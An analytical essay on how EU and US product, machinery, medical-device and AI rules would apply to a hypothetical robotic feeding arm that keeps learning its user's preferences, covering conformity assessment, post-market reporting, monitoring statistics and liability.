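Article 6(1b) covers AI whose failure "would" endanger health and safety, while the Commission's draft, published in May before lawmakers settled the final text, often uses "could". Even under "would", a learned preference about speed, distance or timing most likely counts as a safety component in a device that puts food in people's mouths. A maker might argue that fixed limits on force, speed and distance prevent a wrong preference from endangering anyone, so the learned part falls outside the definition. This argument would be sound if engineers could show that the limits protect every user, and it would encourage them to put the protection in fixed parts of the arm. But no single stopping distance is safe for every user, and a force limit does not prevent choking.

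None of this helps the user of the eating aid, because simple, self-certified class I devices fall outside the high-risk category, according to a lawyer quoted in RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*. The same learned speed could make the same person choke with either device, but only the therapy arm's maker would have to satisfy a notified body about the learning.

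## How do machinery law and ISO 13482 treat a robot that keeps learning?

The eating aid and the therapy arm are both medical devices, but machinery law would cover a version of the invented arm for office workers. From 20 January 2027, the main text will be the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which has rules specifically for machines that learn.

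Those rules also apply to the eating aid, because it must meet any machinery requirements that are more specific than the medical ones, and the Medical Device Regulation has nothing as specific on learning. Its maker would have more requirements to check but would still do all the checking itself.

The regulation may not cover some home robots. It excludes household appliances for domestic use that are already covered by EU law on electrical or radio equipment, such as washing machines with Wi-Fi. The maker of a robot that tidies kitchens might argue that the robot is a household appliance. If that argument succeeded, the regulation's rules on learning would not apply. The regulation also excludes research machines, but only those designed for temporary use in laboratories, so this exclusion would not help a company whose robot works in people's homes.

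### When a notified body has to take part

Under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers assess most machines themselves. Annex I lists the exceptions in two parts. Manufacturers of Part B machines, such as portable chainsaws, can avoid using a notified body if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. For Part A machines, a notified body must take part in the assessment even if the manufacturer follows every available standard.

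Part A has six entries. Four cover familiar hazards, such as vehicle lifts and cartridge-powered nail guns. The other two cover machine learning systems that ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", whether they are in a separate safety component or built into a machine. Outside assessment is therefore compulsory for a learning system only if its behaviour is self-evolving and it ensures a safety function.

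The European Union explains in the preamble that such systems depend on data, are opaque and autonomous, and connect to other systems. These characteristics might considerably increase the probability and severity of harm, whatever the machine is for.

Suppose the invented arm learned its own force limit, so that it pressed more gently on someone with sore gums. Because the limit is a safety function that would evolve, a notified body would have to assess it. The maker could ask the notified body to examine a specimen, approve the maker's whole quality system or verify every unit. Even verifying every unit would miss the differences that the arms later develop through learning, because the check takes place before sale, when they are still identical.

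The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026) confirm that the procedure covers only the embedded system, so the notified body would not assess the rest of the arm. This keeps the work manageable, but it could mean that functions that affect each other are assessed separately. A notified body might approve the learned force limit while the maker alone assessed the learned speed, even though a faster fork hits harder before the limit takes effect.

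### Does a frozen model evolve?

The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so the term could be read to include models that are trained before sale and then stay fixed. Most machine learning models in machinery are of this kind, so if the term includes them, it affects many more companies than those whose products learn in use.

Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, takes the broad view that these frozen models count too. It argues that the regulation concerns what a system can do, not when it learned, and that learned behaviour is hard to predict whether or not the learning continues. Intertek would gain business if this reading prevailed, but the preamble gives the reading some support, since a frozen neural network is just as opaque and dependent on data as one that is still learning.

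The wording of the regulation favours a narrower view. Annex I mentions both self-evolving behaviour and machine learning, and the first phrase would add nothing if every machine learning model evolved. Annex III requires manufacturers to consider hazards that may arise during a product's lifecycle from its "intended evolution", which suggests changes after sale. The preamble also exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen network fits the first of these conditions better than the second, because it can no longer learn but nobody programmed its behaviour in the ordinary sense.

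The narrow reading seems stronger overall, but a manufacturer that relied on it would be taking a risk, because the European Commission has not yet given its view. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an article that tracks the Commission's forthcoming guidance, reports that as of 11 November 2026 the Machinery Expert Group had endorsed four chapters, on cybersecurity, restraint systems, vibration and overhead power lines. The editors had not fully agreed on the draft about AI-supported safety functions. The Commission planned to publish the complete guide by the end of the year, though it will not be legally binding. IBF Solutions also reports that industry representatives have asked for both entries on self-evolving systems to be postponed.

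The table shows who would assess different parts of the office version of the invented arm under each reading.

| Part of the arm | If frozen models count as self-evolving | If only learning after sale counts |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop with ordinary programming | Manufacturer | Manufacturer |
| Protective stop that relies on a frozen mouth tracker | Notified body | Manufacturer |
| Force limit that adapts to each user | Notified body | Notified body |
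| Learned weights on speed and clearance, with no safety function | Manufacturer | Manufacturer |

### A learned objective outside the safety functions

The dispute does not affect the bottom row. The arm's weights evolve on either reading, but the maker included them to suit the user's taste and relies on the force limit and the emergency stop for protection. If the weights do not ensure a safety function, the maker can carry out its own assessment of the whole arm. No one outside the company would then have to examine how the arm learns before it is sold, even though it can learn to bring a fork faster and closer to people's faces.

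The maker may not be entitled to count only the fixed minimum distance as a safety function and leave out the learned weights. The regulation defines a safety function as one that serves to fulfil a protective measure against a risk, and whose failure could increase that risk. Suppose one office worker sits still and likes the fork to stop two centimetres away, while another keeps turning to talk to colleagues and needs it to stop six away. If the maker fixes a minimum of two centimetres for everyone and lets the arm learn the rest, only the learned weights keep the fork at a safe distance from the second worker.

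If the maker's risk assessment relies on the arm learning to stay back, the weights are part of a protective measure and a notified body should assess them. Otherwise, the maker has to show that two centimetres is safe for somebody who may turn round at any moment. The maker could avoid the problem by asking each buyer to set a fixed minimum distance, since a notified body does not need to assess a setting that does not evolve.

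So the gap is smaller than it first appears if the manufacturer is careful. But the manufacturer writes the risk assessment, and it saves time and money by concluding that the weights are a matter of user preference. Authorities can demand the technical documentation, but they often have no reason to until someone has been hurt.

The Commission could close the gap by adding a category to Annex I. It would have to find that the category poses a serious inherent risk and meets a further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. Learned objectives would probably meet the further condition. The serious risk would be harder to establish, because the Commission has to consider accident data from at least the previous four years, and no such data exists for a product not yet on the market.

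### What the manufacturer must still ensure

A manufacturer that does not need a notified body must still meet the essential requirements in Annex III. Several of these deal directly with learning and are stricter than the rules on who does the assessment.

The risk assessment must include hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale as an intended evolution of the machine's behaviour. The invented arm's maker knows the update rule, so it can work out before sale that fifteen "fast" answers in a row would push the weight on clearance below zero. It is less clear whether the requirement covers what happened when the caregiver pushed the fork away from the user's eyes and the arm learned to come in faster. The maker intended the arm to learn from pushes but did not intend that result. The requirement probably still applies, because it would be odd to make manufacturers assess only the changes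 they hoped for, and they must in any case consider reasonably foreseeable misuse and human error.

Section 1.2.1, on control systems, probably contains the most important rule for a learned objective. The European Union requires manufacturers to prevent the machine or its operator from changing settings or rules in ways that "could lead to hazardous situations", including during a learning phase. This applies to any setting, not just to safety functions.

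A literal reading of the rule might forbid the arm from learning at all. ISO 12100, the general standard for assessing machinery risks, defines a hazardous situation as any circumstance in which a person is exposed to a hazard, and a fork near a face is always a hazard. A more workable interpretation is that learning must not raise the risk above the level accepted in the risk assessment. The limits on both weights in the draft plan for the FDA would be a natural way to comply. It would be very hard to show that an arm with no limits on its weights complies.

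Self-evolving machines that operate with some autonomy must also stay within their "defined task and movement space". This requirement would have ruled out the behaviour of the simulated robot that learned to move a spoon behind a patient's head, provided its designers had excluded the region beyond the mouth from that space. An arm that offered food too quickly would still comply, since the fork would never leave the permitted space. The maker could try to define the task more precisely, for example as carrying food to the mouth no more than once every ten seconds.

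Software-based safety systems in these machines must record data about their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. After an accident, the records might show why the force limit did or did not act, but not necessarily how the arm had learned to approach so fast, because the duty covers only systems that ensure safety functions. The records exist only to demonstrate compliance when a national authority asks for them, so this rule gives an injured user no right to see them. Another rule requires machines to collect evidence of changes to their software "or its configuration". If learned weights count as configuration, which seems reasonable, the arm would have to collect evidence of each change to them.

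The regulation also requires that a self-evolving machine can be corrected "at all times" to maintain its inherent safety. It does not specify whether "correct" means stopping the machine, overriding a movement or changing what it has learned. An office worker can stop or override a robot arm by grabbing it. For someone who cannot lift their arms, the eating aid's maker would need to provide a switch or voice command that works in the middle of a movement. An emergency stop alone might not be enough, since the robot would repeat the same habit at the next bite. A command to restore the factory weights would help if those weights were safe for that user.

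The section on ergonomics covers problems that an assessment based only on injury would miss. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must communicate what it is going to do and why, in a way its operator understands. Manufacturers must also reduce discomfort and fatigue as far as possible, taking into account differences in people's strength and stamina and avoiding "a machine-determined work rate". That phrase aptly describes a feeding arm that offers the next bite as soon as the fork is empty, though the drafters probably had assembly lines in mind.

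Under Annex III, if the state of the art makes it impossible to meet a requirement fully, the manufacturer must come as close as it can. A manufacturer could use this rule to excuse an arm that sometimes misinterprets its user, but not an arm whose weights have no limits, because such limits are easy to build.

### Does a user who teaches the arm modify it?

Under Article 18, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's obligations, including a new conformity assessment. If teaching a robot counted as such a modification, a care worker who corrected a feeding arm by pushing its fork back might legally become the arm's manufacturer.

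Ordinary teaching almost certainly does not count as a substantial modification. Such a modification can be digital, but it must be one that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and the arm's manufacturer planned for it to learn. The change must also create a new hazard or increase an existing risk, and must make extra protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. A small change in the weights is unlikely to require such protection.

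The Commission's original 2021 proposal defined substantial modification more broadly. The definition, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)202*, included any change that the manufacturer had not foreseen and that might affect compliance with the essential requirements. Under that wording, an authority could have argued that an arm had been substantially modified when its weights reached values the manufacturer had never considered. The final definition makes that argument much harder.

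Article 18 also exempts non-professional users who modify their own machines for their own use. An office worker who installed a hobbyist's program that doubled the speed of the fork would not become a manufacturer, even if the arm then needed an extra sensor to stop it in time. A care company whose technician did the same to a client's arm might well become one. It is unclear whether the exemption would cover a relative who did it as a favour, because it refers to a person's own machine and own use.

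Treating teaching as a use of the product makes sense, and it keeps responsibility with the company that wrote the learning rule. It also means that planned learning will hardly ever trigger a new assessment, however much the arm learns. The assessment before sale therefore has to cover everything the arm could learn.

### AI requirements due by August 2028

The AI Act's high-risk rules were originally going to apply directly to machinery, alongside the Machinery Regulation. In July 2026, the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI exempted machinery from most of the AI Act. The Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block within two months. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

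The delegated acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis by a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, describes the aim as reorganising manufacturers' obligations without removing them, and adds that the practical effect will depend on what the acts contain. In the meantime, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show that high-risk AI in machinery meets the essential requirements. EUROGIP noted in August 2026 that harmonised standards on AI under the Machinery Regulation were not yet available.

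The AI Act's rule against feedback loops should carry over, because the delegated acts must reflect it. Article 43, which exempts predetermined learning from a new conformity assessment, is not among the requirements they must reflect. Losing this exemption may matter little, since the Machinery Regulation's definition of a substantial modification already excludes changes the manufacturer planned. But manufacturers of learning machines would no longer have a provision that expressly accepts continued learning if they describe it in advance.

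More importantly, the new requirements will apply only to high-risk AI, and AI in a machine is high-risk only if the law requires third-party assessment. The delegated acts will therefore have the same gap as Annex I. A learned force limit would have to meet the rule against feedback loops, but the learned weights would be exempt if the maker had placed them outside the safety functions, even if the arm had sped up only because its user stayed silent.

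VDMA, the German machine builders' association, saw the move as a chance to reduce bureaucracy, but warned during the negotiations that a halfway solution might create more confusion. In November 2025, the Machinery Expert Group endorsed advice from the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery that notified bodies assessing self-evolving safety systems must meet certain competence requirements in the AI Act. This advice is already a small example of such confusion, because it is based on Article 43(3) of the Act, which no longer covers machinery.

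### ISO 13482 and wrong decisions

ISO 13482 contains most of the engineering detail for robots that help people outside factories. The current edition, from 2014, covers "personal care robots" and excludes medical devices, so it could apply to the office version of the invented arm but not to the eating aid. The office version still fits the standard's robot types awkwardly, because it does not move around like a mobile servant robot and it feeds people who could feed themselves.

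The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 treats incorrect autonomous decisions and actions as a separate hazard. The designer has to make sure that a wrong decision does not create an unacceptable risk, for instance by improving the robot's sensors or restricting the situations in which it acts on its own. This goes further than fault analysis, since a robot can make a wrong decision when every part is working. The requirement works best when an observer can recognise the mistake, as when a feeding arm identifies a user's nose as their mouth. If the arm has learned to approach quickly, a fast approach is correct by its own objective, and an engineer watching may not know that the user wanted something else.

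The standard also sets reliability levels for safety functions such as emergency stopping, speed control and force control. Engineers commonly express these as performance levels, which run from a to e. At level d, a safety function must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. If a thousand robot arms each ran for an hour and a half a day, they would total about 550,000 hours a year, so level d would allow, on average, up to roughly one dangerous failure every two years across all of them.

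That is a demanding target for a force limit, but the figure would mean very little for a learned objective, because the chance that the objective is wrong depends on what users teach the arm. Even a perfectly reliable speed limit also does not help a user who needs the fork to move at half that speed.

### The second edition

In mid-2026, ISO listed the second edition of ISO 13482 as a final draft in the approval phase. This edition still excludes medical uses. *Robotics*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, lists a parallel European version as a final draft too.

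ISO's 2024 draft covers fixed, mobile and wearable robots, and these categories suit a feeding arm much better than the first edition's did. Wearable robots, which the first edition called physical assistants, have their own chapter. The committee removed the clauses on person carriers and added clauses on cybersecurity, data privacy and robots that use lifts.

The draft also has a procedure for deciding how reliable a safety function needs to be, based on how severe the harm could be, how likely it is and whether the person could avoid it. For example, a feeding arm's force limit would need to be more reliable for someone with a paralysed neck, who cannot lean back from the fork, than for someone who can. But a person with a paralysed neck would normally be using a medical device, to which the standard does not apply.

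No clause or annex heading in the 2024 draft mentions learning or adaptation. The closest is clause 4.12, "Autonomous decisions and actions", which takes up about two of the draft's 124 pages. The draft distinguishes autonomous, semi-autonomous, manual and maintenance modes, but has no separate mode for teaching. It also has clauses on speed control, force control and limits to the robot's operating space, all of which a designer could use to contain whatever the invented arm learns.

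An annex to the draft links its clauses to the Machinery Regulation's essential requirements. If the Commission publishes a reference to the finished standard, a robot that complies with it will be presumed to meet those requirements, but only those the standard covers. General clauses on autonomous decisions are unlikely to settle how much a weight may change or whose feedback should count, so the arm's maker would have to justify those choices itself.

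### The medical robot standard

The eating aid and the therapy arm need a different standard. IEC 80601-2-78 covers medical robots for rehabilitation, assessment, compensation and alleviation, which interact physically with patients whose movement is impaired. A therapeutic exoskeleton is a typical example, and a feeding arm that compensates for a paralysed arm probably qualifies too. The standard supplements IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for electrical medical equipment.

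This standard builds on the idea of "essential performance", which ISO 13482 does not use in the same way. Essential performance is a clinical function whose loss or deterioration beyond the manufacturer's specified limits would create an unacceptable risk. The maker of the eating aid could specify that the fork must stop between two and six centimetres from the lips and that at least ten seconds must pass between bites. If the arm learned from the user's feedback to wait only five seconds, its essential performance would have deteriorated, even though no part had failed. Engineers could test for that without knowing what the user wanted, but they would still need to decide whether ten seconds was long enough for a particular person to swallow.

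## What does monitoring after sale detect, and what does it miss?

Testing before sale cannot establish how long each future user of a feeding arm will need to swallow, so some of the evidence has to come from people's homes. Manufacturers must collect this evidence and act on it, a duty called post-market surveillance. Most of this duty relies on people reporting events, such as a broken part or an injury. *FDA Oversight* (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025) describes the FDA's frameworks as built for static devices. If the hypothetical arm gradually learns to hurry its user, months may pass without an event that anyone would think to report.

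### Who must report what

Under 21 CFR Part 803, manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. These rules cover Class I devices, so the maker of the eating aid would have to report such injuries even though no FDA reviewer had seen the arm before sale. Hospitals and nursing homes also have reporting duties, but reporting is voluntary for users and their relatives.

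The FDA can also order a manufacturer to study a device already on sale, under section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (Paragon Health Institute, *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, 2025). The manufacturer must then collect and analyse data on the device. In 2014 the FDA ordered such a study of the ReWalk exoskeleton, and the following year it sent the manufacturer a warning letter because the study had not started. This power covers only certain class II and III devices, so the FDA could not use it on a class I robotic arm.

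The agency would like more monitoring of AI devices. *From Bench to Bedside* quotes the agency's 2025 draft guidance as saying that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan". But the draft is about marketing submissions, and the class I arm does not need one.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) imposes broader duties. Under Articles 83 and 84, every manufacturer must actively gather data on its devices, following a written plan with indicators and threshold values for judging whether the balance of benefit and risk has changed. The maker of the class I eating aid must summarise the results in a report, which authorities see only if they ask (Article 85). The therapy arm's maker must write a periodic safety update report, which its notified body can see (Article 86).

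Article 87 covers serious incidents, including those that might have led to death or serious harm but did not. Article 88 requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could affect the balance of benefit and risk. Trend reporting suits a learning robot well, because a hundred coughing fits may reveal a problem that no single one would. However, the manufacturer chooses the baseline and the statistical method.

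From August 2028, the therapy arm's maker will also have to monitor whether its AI still meets the AI Act's high-risk requirements (Article 72). Those include the rule on feedback loops, so the maker might discover that an arm treats silence as approval before that hurts anyone. Article 73, on reporting serious incidents, adds little for medical devices because it leaves the reporting of injuries to the MDR.

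Manufacturers of ordinary machines have fewer duties after sale. They must investigate complaints and test samples where the risks justify it, and alert the authorities if they find that a machine is dangerous. They don't have to write periodic reports. The AI requirements due for machinery by 2028 will add to these duties, but they may not cover learned weights.

| Rules | Version of the invented arm | What the maker must report | Usual deadline |
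|---|---|---|---|
| 21 CFR 803 (US) | Eating aid, therapy arm | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions | 30 days, or 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection |
| MDR (EU) | Eating aid, therapy arm | Incidents that led or might have led to death or serious harm | 15 days, 10 for a death or unexpected serious harm, 2 for a public health threat |
| AI Act (EU) | Therapy arm | Breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |
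| General Product Safety Regulation (EU) | Office arm, if sold to consumers | Accidents that caused death or serious harm | Without undue delay |
| Consumer Product Safety Act (US) | Office arm, if sold to consumers | Defects that could create a substantial hazard, and unreasonable risks of serious injury or death | 24 hours |

### Fewer reports in Europe?

The European Commission's December 2025 proposal to reform the MDR would cut some of this reporting. Manufacturers now update the periodic report at least once a year for class IIb and III devices and every two years for class IIa. According to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025), makers of class IIb and III devices would instead update it after the first year and then every two years, or sooner after a significant change. Makers of class IIa devices, which might include the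 therapy arm, would update it only when necessary.

Manufacturers would also have 30 days instead of 15 to report some serious incidents. Borrás's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* mentions no exceptions, but A&O Shearman's *Medical devices EU Commission proposes MDR and IVDR revision* says the longer deadline would not apply to public health threats, deaths or serious deterioration of health. It would therefore apply mainly to near misses.

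A near miss is the best warning a feeding arm's maker is likely to get, but the arm's objective will keep changing while the maker writes the report. Under the draft plan for the FDA, a weight could cross its whole permitted range in ten meals, or just over three days. With either reporting deadline, the maker would need the arm to save its weights at the moment of the incident. Otherwise, engineers would examine a different objective from the one the arm was using when it nearly choked someone.

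The Commission estimates that its whole package would save more than €3 billion a year. It did not carry out an impact assessment, which it considered neither necessary nor appropriate for targeted simplification.

The industry bases its argument on the Commission's own evaluation, which found that serious incident reports rose by more than 20% while corrective actions rose by only 1%. MedTech Europe's *MDR/IVDR simplification proposal provides a more proportionate approach to life cycle oversight* (2026) infers that the extra reports have not made devices safer. That may be right, but the same figures would appear if companies were slow to act on what they learned. A report that leads to no correction by itself can also help to establish a pattern.

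BEUC, which represents consumer organisations, objects that companies with a commercial interest would decide whether a change was significant enough for an early update. BEUC's *Revision of the EU medical devices regulations* (2026) proposes letting authorities and notified bodies demand an updated report at any time. Patients' groups worry more about what happens after a report. According to the European Patients Forum's *EPF's position on the European Commission's proposal for regulations to simplify rules* (2026), some corrective actions already take years, and devices withdrawn in some countries remain on sale in others.

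Notified bodies also object, though they would lose work under the reform. In RAPS's *Notified body group raises safety concerns about targeted MDR IVDR revision*, a representative says the reform would mean less surveillance and that some smaller bodies could go bankrupt. National governments broadly support the surveillance changes, but several were cautious about their cumulative effect, according to the Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026). The Council adopted its negotiating position on 8 December 2026. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, a statement from the German testing companies' association, warned the same day of safety gaps from fewer independent checks. Parliament aims to vote early in 2027, so the 15-day deadline stands for now.

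### What reports about AI devices contain

The best evidence on how well reporting works comes from the United States, where Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) studied the FDA's public database of adverse events in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*. They linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports between 2010 and 2023. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter, accounted for 594 of the reports. Their makers may have been more diligent about reporting, and the database does not record how often people use each product, so the counts do not establish that these are the worst devices.

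None of the reports gave the location of the event, and 32% gave no date, compared with about 22% for medical devices in general. In one case the glucose meter's manufacturer could not investigate because the user refused to troubleshoot with its staff.

The categories were unreliable too. Both reports filed as deaths involved users of the glucose meter, but the evidence did not connect the device with either death. Another company reported an injury after a heart scan gave a false negative, then found that an analyst had made the mistake and the software had worked. A system for monitoring patients remotely had only two reports, but both were of failures to send emergency alerts. The number of reports therefore gives little idea of how dangerous a device is.

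Newer work has not resolved this. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reported adverse events for 5.2% of AI devices cleared up to July 2023, and recalls for 5.8%, both lower than for other devices cleared through a 510(k). AI devices may be safer, or people may fail to recognise their errors. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorted reports up to August 2024 into 27 categories of device problem, one of which covers all software faults, including those of AI. Another covers adverse events with no identified problem in the device or its use. If someone choked while the invented arm was working to specification, the report could easily be put in that category.

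The data of Babic and colleagues cover 20 device types, none of which is an exoskeleton or a feeding aid. Clinicians have described falls and broken bones during exoskeleton training, which are hard to overlook. There appears to be no published analysis of injury reports for feeding robots, and the Jaco recall and the week-long home study of Obi3 reveal little about a robot that learns.

### Has the arm malfunctioned?

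Suppose the caregiver's pushes, meant to protect the user's eyes, have taught the hypothetical arm to approach the user faster. The user coughs hard at dinner, the caregiver presses the emergency stop, and nobody is hurt. In the United States, the maker's duty to report this depends on whether the arm malfunctioned.

The FDA defines a malfunction as a device's failure to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended, and those specifications include every claim in the labelling. If the maker advertised an arm that "learns how you like to eat", this arm has failed to perform as labelled, and the event is probably reportable. If the maker claimed only that the arm adjusts within tested limits in response to feedback, it has performed as labelled. The narrower claim is easier to prove before sale, but it also means the maker must report fewer events afterwards.

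If a device contributes to a serious injury, the maker has to report it, whether through malfunction, inadequate design or user error. US manufacturers have to report near misses only when they involve a malfunction, so near misses with other causes can go unreported.

EU law handles the coughing fit better. Under the MDR, incidents include deterioration in performance, undesirable side-effects, and user errors caused by the device's ergonomics. A fork that has become too fast for its user fits at least one of these, and choking could have killed the user, so the maker should treat the coughing fit as a serious incident. A good score on the arm's learned objective would be weak evidence that performance has not deteriorated, because the MDR is about performance for the patient.

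Both systems handle slow harm badly. If the user eats a little less at each meal and loses four kilograms over three months, the family may blame the illness and never tell the maker. Babic and colleagues make a similar point about diagnostic software. If a device gives one patient an 80% chance of a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, that case alone doesn't show that the device was wrong. If it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 are ill, it was clearly wrong. One quick bite is equally uninformative, and reports about individual events cannot show a pattern that emerges over hundreds of meals.

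### How many safe meals are enough?

A manufacturer might hope to show that its arms are safe by counting meals without harm. Let *p* be the chance of harm at each meal, and assume that meals are independent. The chance of *n* harmless meals in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

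This is the "rule of three", which also gives the 5% limit for a trial of 60 people. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the maker needs 30,000 meals without harm. For a user eating three meals a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would still mean one harm about every nine years. That user would take 27 years to provide the 30,000 meals, while a thousand such users would take ten days. If one harm occurred, the requirement would rise to about 47,000 meals.

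The ten-day figure is sound for a thousand identical arms, but arms that learn do not stay identical. Suppose ten of the thousand have learned settings that harm their users at 1 meal in 500, while the other 990 never cause harm. Over ten days those ten arms serve 300 meals, with a 55% chance that none causes harm. If so, the maker would announce a rate below 1 in 10,000, which would be correct because the average across all the arms is 1 in 50,000. Yet each of the ten users would have an 89% chance of being harmed at least once in the following year.

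The maker could test each combination of weights separately. The draft plan for the FDA allowed 441 combinations, and a thousand arms would take about twelve years to serve 30,000 meals with each, even if users were spread evenly across them. Engineers could reduce the number of meals needed by assuming that neighbouring combinations carry similar risks, except where the arm switches to another path between them.

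How long the arms have been learning also limits what monitoring can detect. Ten days of meals from new arms are evidence only about arms that have been learning for ten days or less. If a feedback loop takes three months to make an arm dangerous, the maker has to wait three months to see it, however many arms it has sold.

The calculation also assumes that the maker hears about every harm. If the maker hears about one in ten, 30,000 meals without a report show only that the rate of harm is probably below 1 in 1,000 meals.

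### Signals that come before an injury

Waiting for injuries is a slow and unreliable way to find out that an arm has learned the wrong objective. The arm can record events that happen much more often than injuries.

| Signal | What it might reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stops and refused bites | The fork comes too fast, too close or too soon | Some users cannot reach a switch or turn away |
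| Repeated corrections in one direction | The arm keeps misreading what the person means | People may give up correcting it |
| Weights that drift or stay at a limit | One-sided feedback, or a change in the user's condition | The user's tastes may have changed |
| Updates based on silence | A feedback loop | The user may be content |
| Caregiver and user moving the weights in opposite directions | Someone is overruling the user | They may be reacting to different dangers |
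| Coughing, leftovers and longer meals | Harm or discomfort, whatever the user chose | The user may have a cold or dislike the food |

The last row is probably the most valuable, because it doesn't depend on the feedback that trained the arm. Overrides and corrections are easier to log but work worst for the people at greatest risk. People in the shape-sorting experiment were also more inclined to let a clumsy robot's errors pass, so overrides and corrections undercount those errors.

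An alert system would also produce false alarms. Suppose a weekly check catches eight of the ten dangerous arms and wrongly flags 1% of the other 990. Staff would have to call about 18 users in the first week, and fewer than half of the alerts would be genuine. A small company could manage that. With 100,000 arms, staff would have to make nearly 1,800 calls, and managers would be tempted to make the check less sensitive.

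Babic and colleagues suggest that makers of AI devices send the FDA quarterly updates on changes in how people use their products, and check whether similar patients get similar results. Quarterly updates could reveal slow drift across a fleet of feeding arms. For the second check, it would make more sense to compare how often patients cough, since two people with the same diagnosis may reasonably want the arm to feed them differently.

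All of this monitoring reduces privacy. A log of meals shows when someone is at home, how their appetite is changing and perhaps that their swallowing is getting worse. Audio that captures coughing also captures conversations, including those of guests who never agreed to be recorded. EU data protection law treats health data as a special category, which companies may process only on specific grounds such as explicit consent.

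The arm could analyse sound and video itself and send the manufacturer only daily counts and the current weights. This seems the right default, though it makes investigation harder. Engineers would see that the weight on speed had risen and that the user was coughing more, but not the pushes that raised the weight. As a compromise, the arm could keep detailed records for a few weeks and release them only if the user agrees after an incident. Even the weights are revealing, because a stopping distance that grows month by month could disclose a decline that the user has not yet told their family about.

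### Liability when monitoring fails

If monitoring misses the problem and the user is injured, product liability law decides whether the manufacturer pays. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while arms sold earlier remain under the 1985 directive. Under both, a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it was not negligent. The new directive treats software as a product in its own right and applies to the eating aid, the therapy arm and the office arm.

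A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under the new directive, courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after sale, and the specific needs of its intended users. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. An injured user would therefore not have to show that the arm malfunctioned.

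Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they sold the product. This defence would help the maker of a learning arm, because the arm leaves the factory with harmless weights. But the defence fails if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer that can still send updates generally has that control. The user could also argue that the defect was the learning rule, which was there from the start.

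In many countries the manufacturer could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. This would be difficult to argue for unintended learning from pushes, which researchers have described in print for years. Blaming the caregiver would not help much either, because a third party's actions do not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person, although the user's own fault can.

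The user is likely to find proof the hardest part, because they must show a defect, an injury and a link between them. Courts presume a defect after an obvious malfunction, but an arm that smoothly delivers food two seconds too early has not obviously malfunctioned. They can also presume a defect that is likely but excessively difficult to prove because of technical complexity. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and will presume the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to comply. The arm's logs of weights and corrections, if it kept them, would then be important evidence.

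Compensation covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. A user whose robot hurried them through meals for a year would get no compensation if they had no injury a doctor would recognise.

A successful claim is also worth little if the company cannot pay. The MDR currently requires medical device manufacturers to have enough financial cover for claims over defective products, in proportion to the company's size and the risk. The reform would delete this requirement, along with the authorities' duty to help injured patients obtain documents about the device. BEUC wants to keep both and notes that the Commission has not justified removing either.

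## Can safety be shown without certifying the objective itself?

Compensation comes only after someone has been hurt, so the maker of a feeding arm that learns from its user needs evidence of safety before the first meal. Nobody knows the user's true weights, so the maker can't check the learned weights against them. It may not need to, because engineers can instead put fixed limits around the learning software, restrict the weights it may learn, test how it learns, or keep records that let other people check and reverse its changes.

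### Fixed limits around the learner

In run-time assurance, a simple, verified mechanism overrides an unverified main controller, which can be a pilot or a neural network. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) introduces the idea with an incident from May 2016, when a student pilot passed out in a hard turn and the F-16 dropped more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS calculated that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, levelled its wings and pulled it up. The proof of safety does not depend on how the main controller works, so engineers need not repeat the proof when the controller changes. That would suit a robot arm whose objective may change after every meal.

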